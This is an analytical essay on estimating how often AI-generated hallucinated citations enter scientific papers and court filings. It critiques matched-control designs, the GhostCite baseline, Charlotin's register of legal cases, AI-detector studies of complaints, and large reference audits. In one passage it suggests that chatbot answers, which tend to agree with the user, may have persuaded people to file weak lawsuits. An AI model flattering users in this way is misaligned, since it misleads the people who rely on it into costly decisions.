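With matched controls, researchers compare each AI user with a similar non-user, for instance one in the same field and month. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) applies this method to 806 software projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, and dates each adoption from the configuration files that Cursor users leave in the project's history. Matching is necessary because projects that adopt Cursor may have been more active to begin with. But researchers can match only on recorded traits, and no database records how rushed an author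 was. Rushed authors may both use AI more and check their work less.

The last design compares the same author before and after adopting AI, which removes stable differences between people, such as carefulness. It requires an adoption date and assumes that nothing else about the author's work changed then. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the date of each author's first abstract that an AI detector flagged as the adoption date. After that date, authors posted 36.2% more papers than similar non-adopters on arXiv and 59.8% more on SSRN, an archive for the social sciences.

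In their *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026), Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet object to dating LLM adoption by an author's first flagged abstract. An author who posts five papers in a month has five chances to be flagged, so the first flag tends to fall in a productive period. To test this, they replaced the detector with random flags, and then with a rule that flagged any abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find". They also ran the real detector on years before the technology existed. Output appeared to rise after "adoption" in every test. In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026), Kusumegi's group maintains that the association is real, using designs that avoid the problem, such as dating adoption in one year and measuring output in another.

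The placebo tests show that the original design could have found an effect where none existed, though they don't show that AI has no effect on productivity. A study of errors could have a worse version of this problem. If it dated AI adoption from an author's first invented reference, there would by definition be no invented references before that date, and AI would appear to have caused every invented reference in the study.

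### The baseline in *GhostCite*

The archive study in *GhostCite* is a before-and-after comparison simple enough to recompute. Xu and colleagues extracted 2.2 million citations from 56,381 papers at AI and security conferences. Their software searched for each title in databases and on the web, and flagged 2,530 citations. Sixteen research assistants then searched for these by hand for about a month. They found 1,301 of the works, classed 490 citations as websites and other non-academic sources, and confirmed 739 as invalid, of which 603 were untraceable and 136 were garbled references to real works.

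The invalid citations were in 604 papers. The share of papers with at least one averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and reached 1.61% in 2025. With 0.89% as the baseline, the excess is 0.72 percentage points and

$$\text{attributable share} = \frac{1.61 - 0.89}{1.61} \approx 45\%.$$

About 235 papers from 2025 had an invalid citation. At the old rate, there would have been about 130, so whatever changed accounts for the other 105 or so. The calculation doesn't identify which papers those are.

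ChatGPT was already available in 2023 and 2024, though. If it produced some of the invalid citations from those years, then 0.89% is higher than the human baseline and 45% is too low. Years before 2023 would make a cleaner baseline. The yearly shares from 2020 to 2024 all lie between 0.76% and 0.98%, so the 2020–2022 average does too. A baseline of 0.76% gives an attributable share of 53%, and one of 0.98% gives 39%. Random variation adds about as much uncertainty as the choice of years. Because so few papers were affected, it alone gives the original 45% estimate a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 53%.

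AI-assisted writing was already common in computer science by 2024, as Liang's group found, but the share of papers with invalid citations had hardly changed. The arrival of ChatGPT therefore does not easily explain the later rise in fake references. Xu and colleagues suggest that early chatbots had little effect on reference lists, and that the rise came in 2025 because AI agents could write whole sections with references. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and they say that their data do not establish causality.

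The excess is also a net figure, because AI can remove errors as well as add them. Bianchi and colleagues report that their checker could propose a correct fix for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified. Suppose authors in 2025 used such tools to remove half of the invalid citations they would otherwise have left in. Then people would account for only about 0.45 of the 1.61 points, and AI for about 72% of the affected papers. The 45% would still measure how far AI had raised the rate, but it would greatly understate the share of errors that came from AI.

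### What else changed

Part of the increase could have come from real sources that databases had not yet indexed. Works cited in a 2020 paper have had years to appear in databases, but a 2025 paper may cite a preprint posted a month earlier. AI use may make this worse even when it invents nothing. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted AI cited works that were on average 0.38 years newer, and were 11.9% more likely to cite books. Newer works and books are presumably harder to match than older journal articles. The manual search in *GhostCite* is a good safeguard, since it removed 71% of the flags, but it may still have failed more often for very recent sources.

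An increase in the number of papers does not by itself raise the percentage with a bad reference, but longer reference lists do. If the error rate per reference is constant, a paper with twice as many references is about twice as likely to contain a bad one. To explain the jump to 1.61%, however, reference lists in 2025 would have to be about 80% longer than the average of the previous five years, which is hard to believe. More submissions also leave reviewers less time for each paper, but in a survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 of 30 reviewers already did not check references thoroughly, so there was little checking for time pressure to reduce.

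The mix of authors may also have changed. Zhao and colleagues audited 111 million references and found that last authors on arXiv papers with hallucinated citations had 62.1% fewer earlier papers than matched controls. Inexperienced people presumably make more mistakes with or without AI. If newcomers wrote 30% of the 2025 papers in *GhostCite* and none of the earlier ones, their error rate without AI would have to be nearly four times that of established authors to account for the whole increase. That seems too high for papers that passed review at selective conferences, but newcomers probably account for some of the increase.

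New authors are a bigger problem in the courts. The average number of federal civil cases filed by people without lawyers rose from 4,152 to 6,423 per quarter after ChatGPT's release, and Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI came disproportionately from first-time filers. Some of these people might not have sued without AI, in which case there would be no complaint to compare with the AI-assisted one. Others might have written a plain account of what happened to them and cited nothing. Complaints with signs of AI contain more citations than the rest, which creates more chances for error. Estimating how AI changes a given complaint is therefore different from estimating how many more bad citations reach the courts because AI exists.

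Closer scrutiny can raise the count of errors even when the underlying rate hasn't changed, which is a serious concern wherever the record depends on someone noticing. *Mata* gave lawyers a reason to look up their opponents' cases, so a fabrication like the one from 2009 is now more likely to be caught. Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden ‘AI Tax’ May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025) describes misquotation and misrepresentation in briefs as familiar to judges and only the volume as new, but some of that volume may come from closer checking.

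Observers may also be too quick to assume that AI was the cause. LawSites' *Sixth Circuit slaps steep sanctions on two lawyers for fake citations* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court fined two Tennessee attorneys $15,000 each over briefs with more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations. The court did not expressly find that AI had generated them. *GhostCite* largely avoids the problem of scrutiny because Xu and colleagues applied one procedure to all six years. The remaining risk is that a human checker gives up sooner on a strange reference in a 2025 paper than on one in a 2020 paper.

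Finally, some people fabricate references on purpose. Paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers, need references for those papers and may want to inflate their customers' citation counts. Bienz and colleagues traced one nonexistent conference paper to a half-finished manuscript on ResearchGate, a site where anyone can upload papers. Someone uploaded it on the submission deadline of the paper that cited it, and later added about 40 similar manuscripts to the same profile. AI is not responsible for references that a mill would have invented by hand, even if a model wrote them, but it is at least partly responsible if it made the mill cheap enough to run. Mills are probably less common at selective conferences than in the wider literature, so they are unlikely to explain much of the rise reported in *GhostCite*.

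None of these changes looks large enough to raise the rate by 80% at the same eight conferences. Together they could explain some of the increase, so the 45% figure is best treated as an estimate of the combined effect of everything that changed in 2025, not of AI alone. AI is still the most likely main cause.

### When everyone uses AI

All four designs need documents that AI has not influenced, and by Holzwarth and colleagues' estimates, few new biomedical papers are still free of that influence. Suppose AI adds $e$ errors to an average AI-assisted document, and the AI-assisted share is $a_1$ in one group and $a_0$ in the other. The difference in their error rates is then $(a_1 - a_0)\,e$. If the shares are 90% and 10%, the difference is 80% of $e$. If they are 95% and 85%, it is 10% of $e$, which ordinary differences between the groups can easily hide.

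People who appear to write without AI are likely to be unusual. They may be more careful than their colleagues, or they may use AI and be better at removing the signs that detectors look for. Comparing authors with their own earlier work avoids this problem, but a student who started writing in 2024 may have no earlier work without AI. The remaining baseline is papers from before 2023, which become less relevant every year as conferences grow and reference software changes.

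Even documents written without AI no longer give a clean baseline, because their authors may copy references that AI invented, and these will count as human errors. Bienz and colleagues warn that a hallucinated reference, once published, may enter the records of services such as Google Scholar, where other authors pick it up. In the *GhostCite* survey, 72.6% of respondents relied on Google Scholar's "cite" button for their references, and 41.5% of authors admitted pasting entries without checking them. An invented paper can therefore spread in the same way as the page number that 78 physicists got wrong.

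An experiment could assign some authors to work without AI. But people who have come to depend on AI may well make more mistakes without it than authors made in 2022, before they had it.

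## What do court filings show, and why is a list of cases not a rate?

Most public figures about AI errors in court come from a register of decisions that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started in April 2025. He had noticed how little data there was on hallucinations in the law and wanted to know whether they were a problem. The register had 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think this is many, "all things considered".

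A case qualifies for Charlotin's list if a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. One side's accusation is not enough, but Charlotin includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged AI use, and calls this a judgment call. Most entries, but not all, concern fake citations. For example, Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer in 2023 over a filing that came with a fable co-written with ChatGPT.

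Each case is one entry, however many errors it involved. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca* lists ten fabricated cases, seven misrepresented ones and one with false quotations. Not every entry records a punishment. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the rows in the register's data file on October 12, 2026 and found warnings and orders to explain as well as penalties. Of 587 American entries involving a lawyer, 116 recorded a professional sanction.

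### From a false citation to an entry

The equation for recorded errors included $d$, the probability that someone notices an error once it is public. For an error to enter Charlotin's register, three more things have to happen after that: the court has to write about the error, the decision has to become public, and Charlotin has to find it. So

$$d = d_{\text{notice}} \times d_{\text{write}} \times d_{\text{publish}} \times d_{\text{find}},$$

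where each factor is the probability of that step, given that the steps before it happened.

For an invented case in a brief to be caught, an opponent or a judge has to look it up. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* calls checking an opponent's citations a professional obligation, but self-represented litigants don't have a lawyer's training and usually don't have a subscription to a commercial legal database. Many lawsuits also end before anyone has much reason to check. Cohen-Sasson studied a sample of recent complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in *The New Pro Se*, and about 40% of the cases that had ended did so before the defendant answered.

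Even if someone notices a bad citation, the judge may not write about it. The parties may settle, or the judge may decide the case on another ground and ignore the citation. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy dispute in which a dissenting judge on the federal appeals court in Chicago complained of "an astonishing number of erroneous and even hallucinated citations". The majority only reminded the lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", so without the dissent a reader of the decision might not have learned that anything serious had happened.

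Whether a ruling is published depends on the country and the court, and a search of published judgments misses any ruling that a judge gave orally and nobody transcribed. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases from 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. One involved a police officer who had Microsoft's Copilot write an emotional victim statement, which is not a citation error. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 cases by covering the whole United Kingdom and including suspected cases. The two totals differ by a factor of four mainly because the lists have different rules.

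Finally, Charlotin has to learn of the decision. He relies on referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and his coverage is especially strong in the United States, where court information is more accessible. Slashdot's *'AI Slop' in Court Filings* describes lawyers who help by setting alerts in legal databases for phrases such as "fabricated cases" and "nonexistent cases". If a judge writes only that the court could not find an authority, the decision may not trigger these alerts.

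The probabilities of the four steps multiply, so small changes in each can have a large combined effect. If each step lets half of the cases through, one false citation in 16 becomes an entry. If each step then lets 60% through, about one in eight does. The register would grow about twice as fast even if people filed the same number of false citations.

### Is the problem growing or shrinking?

All four probabilities have plausibly risen. *Mata* made opponents more watchful and gave judges a ruling to cite, and press coverage of the register presumably brought in more referrals. Charlotin gave four or five interviews a week during the register's first six months.

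eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) nevertheless interprets the register's growth, from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in December, mainly as growth in failures. It raises the objection that people have become better at finding cases, and replies that better searches should also have turned up many cases from 2023 and 2024. This is a sensible test of the last step, but not of the earlier ones. Nobody can now find a 2023 ruling about a fake citation that the judge never noticed.

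Later totals suggest that searches turn up many older decisions. Ochsner, in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, put the register at 712 cases in December 2025, when Charlotin was adding five or six a day. Robert's quarterly figures add up to 1,390 cases for 2026, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 for earlier years. If the quarters refer to decision dates, the register has gained 232 decisions from 2025 or earlier since Ochsner wrote. The last days of December could account for perhaps 60 of these, but the other 170 or so were probably found only in 2026.

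Still, searching alone can't explain all of the growth. Vaquill counted 14 American entries involving lawyers from 2024 and 207 from 2025, a fifteenfold increase. In Shah and Levy's study, the share of federal complaints that an AI detector flagged tripled between the same years, from 3.5% to 10.5%. If lawyers' use of AI in briefs grew at a similar rate, a factor of about five remains unexplained. The counts can't show whether lawyers took more citations from models, lawyers checked them less, models invented more, a larger share of the errors reached the register, or some combination of these.

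In 2026 the trend appeared to reverse. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to November 23. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. He may be right, but recent decisions have also had less time to be added to the register. It grew by 150 cases between October 10 and November 23. At most 117 of those were decided in the fourth quarter, so at least 33 were decided earlier. Judges may also have become less inclined to write about a familiar kind of mistake.

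In June 2026, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson had concluded the opposite, that filings with false citations were growing steadily. Part of their evidence was a curve of the cumulative number of known filings. A cumulative count never falls, so the curve would have kept climbing even if new cases had become rarer every month. Their laboratory tests of ChatGPT models are a better reason to doubt that improved models explain the decline, since failure rates did not fall consistently from one version to the next.

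Dividing the number of known cases by the number of lawsuits doesn't give AI's failure rate. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million American court cases filed since January 2023, or one in 42,000. But the 955 have passed all four steps, and the 40 million include every lawsuit in which nobody used AI. If only one false citation in 16 became known, the true figure would be about one in 2,600 lawsuits. Even that would be a poor estimate of the risk to someone who files a brief that a chatbot wrote.

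### Who appears in the register

By Vaquill's count, 885 of the 1,492 American entries (59%) concern self-represented litigants and 587 concern lawyers. About 20 concern others, including expert witnesses, judges and prosecutors.

For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn downloaded the register on October 9, 2025, and removed three errors and 160 American cases with self-represented litigants, which left 114 cases involving lawyers or paralegals. She read the court orders to find out whom each lawyer represented, and looked up the size of each firm. In 64 cases (56%) the lawyer represented the plaintiff, and in 35 (31%) the defendant. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 65 were lawyers practising alone and 51 were firms of two to 25 lawyers, together 90% of the total.

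Pfefferkorn concludes that the typical case is a solo or small practice using ChatGPT for a plaintiff. This accurately describes the entries but doesn't show that small firms are more likely to file false citations. If small firms file 60% of all lawyers' briefs, a 90% share of the entries means their briefs are six times as likely to appear in the register as those from larger firms. If they file 90% of the briefs, the risks are equal, and if they file 95%, larger firms' briefs are more likely to appear. Pfefferkorn describes the profession as dominated by small and solo practices but gives no figure for their share of filings.

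The entries are also not independent. Five lawyers appear in more than one of the 114 cases, and one of them appears in four cases within 30 days.

Federal civil cases provide a rough denominator for self-represented litigants, who appeared in 16.8% of them in fiscal 2025, excluding prisoners' cases, according to Shah and Levy. They account for 60% of the register's American entries for self-represented litigants and lawyers combined. Dividing the ratio of self-represented litigants to lawyers in the register by the corresponding ratio in federal cases suggests that self-represented litigants are more than seven times as likely as lawyers to enter the register. However, the register also covers state courts, where self-representation is far more common, so 16.8% is too low a denominator.

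The groups also differ in how likely their errors are to be noticed. Federal courts screen many complaints from self-represented litigants for frivolousness, and the opponent usually has a lawyer with access to a legal database. A lawyer who cites an invented case against someone without a lawyer is less likely to be caught. The parties are best placed to notice an invented case in a judge's ruling, and the losing side has the most reason to look. Large firms may have staff who remove false citations before filing. If so, their low share of entries would reflect good checking, and the models they use could be as unreliable as anyone else's.

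The counts for each model are not failure rates either. The tool is identified in only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. By October 2026, Vaquill had found a named tool in 117 of the 587 lawyer entries. About 57 of these mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model, 14 mentioned Anthropic's Claude, and 30 to 40 named a product sold specifically to lawyers. ChatGPT may come first because more lawyers use it. It is also the name a lawyer or judge is most likely to use for any chatbot.

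### How many filings involve AI?

Calculating a rate also requires a count of all filings prepared with AI, including those with no errors. Two studies of federal complaints provide part of that count.

Shah and Levy drew 200 complaints for each year from 2019 to 2026. They picked a random day, then a random civil case from that day, and took the first document in its file. They kept the document if its description matched a complaint or petition, it had at least 500 characters of text, and it did not come from a prisoner. After removing the standard court header, they ran the text through Pangram, an AI-writing detector, and flagged any complaint with a positive probability of AI writing. The flagged share was 1.0% in 2023 and 18.0% in early 2026. With only 200 complaints behind it, the 18.0% figure has a 95% interval of about 13% to 24%.

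Shah and Levy's source was RECAP, an archive of federal court documents that users of a browser extension upload automatically. These users are disproportionately attorneys, journalists and researchers, and the archive underrepresents complaints by self-represented litigants. If those litigants use AI more than attorneys do, as Shah and Levy suspect, the true share is higher.

Cohen-Sasson studied 12,842 complaints from fiscal years 2018 to 2025, all by self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights cases or a category called "other statutory". The study's measure of AI writing combines three indicators: sentences of more uniform length, a higher density of words that AI overuses, and a more varied vocabulary within short stretches of text. Cohen-Sasson ranked the complaints on each indicator, averaged the ranks, and flagged those above a threshold equivalent to the 75th percentile on all three.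 The share of complaints flagged rose from its level before ChatGPT by 13.9 percentage points for free-form complaints and 4.3 points for those on standard court forms. For free-form complaints, the increase was 15.4 points with a looser threshold and 10.3 with a stricter one.

The best evidence that these indicators measure AI use is that they increasingly occur together. If they were unrelated, about 1.6% of complaints filed before ChatGPT's release would have been in the top quarter on all three. The actual share was 2.1%, and it rose to 8.3% after the release, 2.6 times the share expected if the indicators were unrelated. Cohen-Sasson also reports a correlation of 0.94 between the flagged share and the number of weekly ChatGPT users, but this is weaker evidence because any two quantities that rise for three years will be strongly correlated.

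| | Shah and Levy | Cohen-Sasson |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints examined | 1,600 | 12,842 |
| Who filed them | Anyone except prisoners, mostly with lawyers | Self-represented plaintiffs in two categories |
| Sign of AI | Commercial detector | Three text indicators |
| Check on older complaints | 1 of 800 flagged | Earlier flagged share subtracted |
| Result | 1.0% (2023) to 18.0% (early 2026) | Net 13.9% of free-form complaints after ChatGPT |

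The 13.9% is an average over about three years, so it is best compared with the 5% average of Shah and Levy's figures for 2023 to 2025. The higher figure for self-represented plaintiffs fits the suspicion that they use AI more, and the Stanford estimates for state courts show a difference in the same direction. But the detectors also differ, and either may miss a large share of AI-assisted complaints.

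Neither study reports how many of the complaints cited nonexistent cases. Shah and Levy list citation hallucinations among topics for future work. Their figures and Cohen-Sasson's therefore estimate the AI-assisted share $a$ for complaints, but not for briefs.

In fiscal 2025, 41,490 federal cases had a self-represented litigant. If AI helped to write the complaint in a tenth of them, that is about 4,000 cases in one year and one court system. Charlotin's register has 885 entries for self-represented litigants from all American courts and all years. Either most AI-assisted filings contain no false citations, or most false citations never become entries, or both, and these counts can't show which.

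### The Georgetown critique

In its response to Shah and Levy, Georgetown Law objects both to the detector and to the claim that AI is driving the rise in self-representation. It offers economic hardship as an alternative explanation. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who can't pay their debts get sued and can't afford a lawyer. It also notes that federal agencies cut back their enforcement of consumer and civil rights law in 2025, which left people to bring such cases themselves.

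Shah and Levy's data count against a simple version of the debt explanation. If more people were being sued over debts, cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer should have increased. They fell from an average of 4,650 a year before ChatGPT to 3,896 in fiscal 2025, while cases in which only the plaintiff lacked one rose from 19,705 to 39,167. This does not rule out the debt explanation, because hardship could also lead people to sue lenders and credit agencies. The retreat of federal agencies is a plausible contributor to the jump in 2025, but the self-represented share had already risen from 11.4% to 14.5% in fiscal 2024, before the retreat began.

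Georgetown Law is right that the data do not fully support the causal claim. Shah and Levy write in their introduction that they do not claim to identify a causal effect, but in their conclusion they call the increase "technology-driven". They also describe the self-represented share as stable through the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009, while Georgetown Law reads the same data as showing a rise from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012.

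None of this affects the estimate that 18% of complaints showed signs of AI in early 2026, which depends only on the detector, Pangram. Georgetown Law objects that the benchmark behind Pangram did not include legal text, but Pangram flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which largely answers the concern about false positives. The objection that a detector may miss paraphrased or partly human text is sound, but it implies that 18% is too low. Georgetown Law also describes all 1,600 complaints as filings by self-represented litigants, although the sample includes complaints by lawyers.

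### Do AI-assisted complaints fail more often?

No count of errors in the AI-assisted complaints is available, but their outcomes in court can be compared with those of other complaints. Cohen-Sasson found that 61.1% of the flagged free-form complaints ended in dismissal, compared with 53.6% of the unflagged ones. The comparison covers only cases that had ended, 406 flagged and 1,911 unflagged. The difference of 7.5 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance in samples of this size, but that does not mean AI caused it.

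The problem is confounding, which occurs when something else affects both the use of AI and the outcome. People who filed flagged complaints were more often first-time filers (79.4% against 70.2%), and first-time filers presumably make more procedural mistakes with or without a chatbot. The share of complaints flagged also varied by region, from 15% in the Ninth Circuit on the west coast to a third in the Tenth Circuit, which covers several states around Colorado. If judges in the Tenth Circuit dismiss more cases, the flagged group will look worse for that reason alone. Cohen-Sasson could largely rule out poverty, another likely confounder, because a similar share of plaintiffs in both groups had a fee waiver.

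Nobody measured the merits of the cases. People whose claims lawyers had turned down may be more likely to ask a chatbot for help. Others may have sued only because AI made it easy, or because a model's answers, which tend to agree with the user, convinced them that they had a good case. AI would then have encouraged weak lawsuits, which is a different effect from spoiling good ones with bad drafting.

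The dates of the complaints may matter most. AI use rose quickly, so the flagged complaints are on average more recent, and a recent case can appear in the comparison only if it ended quickly. Suppose that half of all complaints end in dismissal after six months and the other half end in some other way after 18 months, whether or not AI wrote them. Among cases filed two years ago, half of those that have ended were dismissals. Among cases filed one year ago, all of them were. Let $r$ be the share of a group's cases that are one year old, with the rest being two years old. The dismissal rate among cases that have ended is then

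$$\frac{0.5}{1 - r/2}.$$

If $r$ takes the invented values of 36% for flagged complaints and 13% for unflagged ones, this gives 61% and 53%. A difference in dates could therefore produce nearly the same gap even if AI had no effect. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that many recent cases are still pending and that the results may change as those cases end.

Shah and Levy avoid this problem by following every case for the same length of time. They include only cases filed at least 180 days before the end of their data and examine the outcomes of those that ended within 180 days of filing. Judges dismissed about 60% of these cases before ChatGPT and 63% afterwards, and settlements rose from about 20% to 23%. This comparison is between periods, not between flagged and unflagged complaints, so it could easily miss an effect on AI-assisted complaints alone. If a tenth of recent complaints were AI-assisted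 and courts dismissed those 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate would rise by less than one point.

Misclassified complaints have the opposite effect, making any real difference between the groups look smaller. Some flagged complaints would have scored just as high before ChatGPT, and some unflagged ones were surely AI-assisted.

Plaintiffs' win rates are even less informative because they are based on so few wins. Among cases with a clear judgment, plaintiffs won about three of 47 with flagged complaints (6.4%) and about 28 of 333 with unflagged ones (8.4%).

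A better comparison would match complaints by filing date, court, type of case and the plaintiff's experience, and follow each for the same length of time. Even then, dismissal would be a poor measure of AI error, because courts can dismiss cases that contain no false citations, such as when the court lacks jurisdiction or the plaintiff stops responding.

### An audit that would give a rate

Finding the true rate requires checking filings that nobody has complained about. An auditor could draw a random sample from a complete list of the briefs and motions filed in certain courts in one year, look up every citation, and have a person check any that are missing from the databases. Doing the same for briefs from before November 2022 would give the human baseline. Separate samples for lawyers and self-represented litigants would show the risk for each group, which the register cannot show.

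RECAP would not be a suitable source by itself because its users decide what it contains. The federal courts' own system, PACER, has the full dockets. State court files would be harder to collect because they are scattered, but Hicks reports that the Free Law Project will soon add dockets and filings from courts in five states.

The audit could be a manageable size. If 10 of 1,000 sampled filings contained an invented case, the estimated rate would be 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. Suppose each filing has 20 citations and a tenth of them are missing from the free database CourtListener, as in the older briefs that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson collected. A person would then have to check about 2,000 citations across the sample, fewer than the 2,530 that research assistants for *GhostCite* checked in about a month. If the true rate were closer to one in 1,000, the sample would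 need to be about ten times larger.

AI could reduce the work of human checkers but not yet replace them. In Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's test, a system built on GPT-5 that could search legal databases caught 84.4% of the planted errors. Judging by its combined score for sensitivity and precision, only about 41% of its flags were correct, even though a quarter of the citations in the test were wrong. False citations are presumably much rarer in ordinary briefs, so nearly all of its flags there would be false alarms.

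The auditor could also estimate $d$ directly by checking whether the register lists each filing found to contain an invented case. If it listed none of ten such filings, $d$ would probably be below about 26%.

Nobody appears to have published such an audit of court filings. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a proposal by Oliver Roberts to make courts report AI-related sanctions to a central office. The list of sanctions would then be more complete, but it would still leave out every error that went unnoticed or unpunished.

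Researchers at Filevine, a legal software company, have checked citations on a small scale. They started with 1,314 potential cases, kept the 68 federal cases with attorney-written filings and accessible records, and ran 2,073 citations through the company's own tool, which verified 61.8%. But courts had already sanctioned or admonished someone over each of these filings, so the result doesn't measure how often an ordinary filing contains a false citation.

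## How many references in scientific papers did AI invent, and why do the counts differ?

Researchers have checked the references in whole archives of scientific papers, including papers that nobody had complained about. Nobody has published a similar audit of court filings. Two of the largest audits of scientific papers appeared in May 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 146,932 invented references entered four archives in 2025. Topaz's group, in a letter to *The Lancet*, reports 4,046 over about three years in one of those archives, PubMed Central, a free collection of biomedical papers. The two results conflict, because Zhao and colleagues estimate that 8,140 entered PubMed Central in August 2025 alone.

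### From 111 million references to an excess

Zhao and colleagues collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dated 2020 to 2025. They used preprints from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social sciences and law). They also used a random tenth of the journal articles in PubMed Central.

They first searched for the title of each reference in a combined copy of two large indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, gives the rules for a match. A title matched if it differed from an indexed one by at most three characters, if one of the two began or ended with the other, or if turning one into the other took insertions and deletions of at most 10% of their combined length. For two titles of 80 characters, the last rule allows 16 insertions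 and deletions, enough to replace one eight-letter word with another. An invented title that close to a real one would count as real. This step matched 95.1% of the references.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then sorted the remaining references and discarded those to news articles, government reports and other non-scholarly works. That reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%. The software had sometimes mistaken a journal's name for a title, so a language model extracted the titles again. A second search lowered the share to 1.54%.

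In the last step, the researchers searched Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if Scholar listed the work itself or showed at least three citations of it. One citation was not enough because Scholar also creates entries from reference lists, so an invented paper can appear there because someone cited it.

Some references remained unmatched even in 2020, long before ChatGPT. The unmatched rate was roughly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treat that level as the human baseline and any rise above it as invention by AI. They estimate the excess in month $t$, written $\epsilon_t$, with a regression that compares each month with November 2022. The regression gives every cited journal its own baseline, so a shift towards badly indexed journals doesn't look like a rise in invention. If $R_t$ is the number of references in that month, the estimated number of invented ones is

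$$N_t = R_t \times \epsilon_t.$$

The method never decides whether a particular reference is invented. For August 2025 it gives these results:

| Archive | Excess rate | Estimated invented references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

To estimate a total for all of 2025, the researchers fitted an exponential curve to the monthly numbers and used it to fill in the last months of the year. PubMed Central contributes almost two thirds of the August total. The 8,140 must be scaled up, because at an excess of 0.27% it implies three million references in one month, and the sample contains only 19 million for six years. Presumably the sample had an excess of about 814, which the researchers multiplied by ten. This procedure is sound, but most of the headline number therefore depends on the disputed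 archive.

Several of their choices lower the estimate. They left out the 18.2% of references that had no explicit title. In PubMed Central, they also left out references to any journal or other venue that appeared fewer than ten times before 2023, because many unmatched references there pointed to real work in other languages. A journal name made up by a model would also fall below that threshold, so this rule probably removes some of the most blatant fabrications.

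### Signs of AI in the excess

Zhao and colleagues ran several tests of whether AI caused the excess over the old baseline. They used Pangram to score AI writing in 127,182 arXiv abstracts and found that subfields with more AI writing had more invented references, with a correlation of 0.441. When they replaced Pangram with mixture estimation, the correlation was 0.363. Squaring these figures shows that AI use accounts for 13% to 19% of the variation between subfields, so the relationship is loose. Subfields where AI is popular may also attract more newcomers, who make more mistakes anyway. The same relationship holds between individual papers, but careless authors could produce it if they use AI more and check their references less.

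The names in the invented references are better evidence that a model made them up. The real scientists named in them had published 68.8% more papers than the authors in comparable genuine references. This fits invention because a model that generates probable names would favour famous ones, whereas works that are merely missing from an index should tend to have obscure authors.

Most of the affected papers contain only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by 0.1 points. This is consistent with authors accepting some of a chatbot's suggestions without checking them, and a handful of wholly fraudulent papers is unlikely to explain the rise. SSRN is a partial exception, where the same shares rose by 7.4 and 2.0 points.

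The timing is harder to explain, because the steepest rise began only in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. According to CIDRAP, Topaz's group attributes the delay to the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a paper. That can't be the main reason, because the rise began at about the same time on arXiv, where authors post papers without waiting for a journal. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise may instead have come from AI products gaining search functions and research assistants that compile citations automatically.

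Zhao and colleagues compared accepted papers with 30,981 submissions that moderators rejected to get their survival estimate of 78.8% for arXiv. By August 2025, 2.2% of references in rejected submissions were invented, 4.5 times the share in accepted ones. But arXiv's moderators don't routinely check references, so they probably rejected most of these submissions for other reasons.

The 85.3% survival rate from preprint to journal comes from 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and later appeared in PubMed Central. The sample excludes preprints that journals turned down, so 85.3% overstates how many invented references survive the whole process. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in *Nature*, gives some idea of what the sample leaves out. The head of Grounded AI, which checks references for publishers, said its tool flags about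 ten times as many problematic citations in submissions as in published work. One journal editor rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references.

### The *Lancet* audit

Topaz started the other audit after making a mistake himself. He told 林 (2026), in an interview for *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and then checked every citation because he knew that models invent them. An editor at the journal still found one that did not exist.

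His group examined 2,471,758 papers that appeared in PubMed Central between January 2023 and mid-February 2026. Publishers and archives label many references with a PubMed identifier, the number of one article in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. For each of these references, software fetched the numbered article's record and compared it with the reference. If the two differed, the software searched for the cited title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. According to CIDRAP, the group recorded a reference error if the title existed under a different number, and a fabricated reference if no database contained it.

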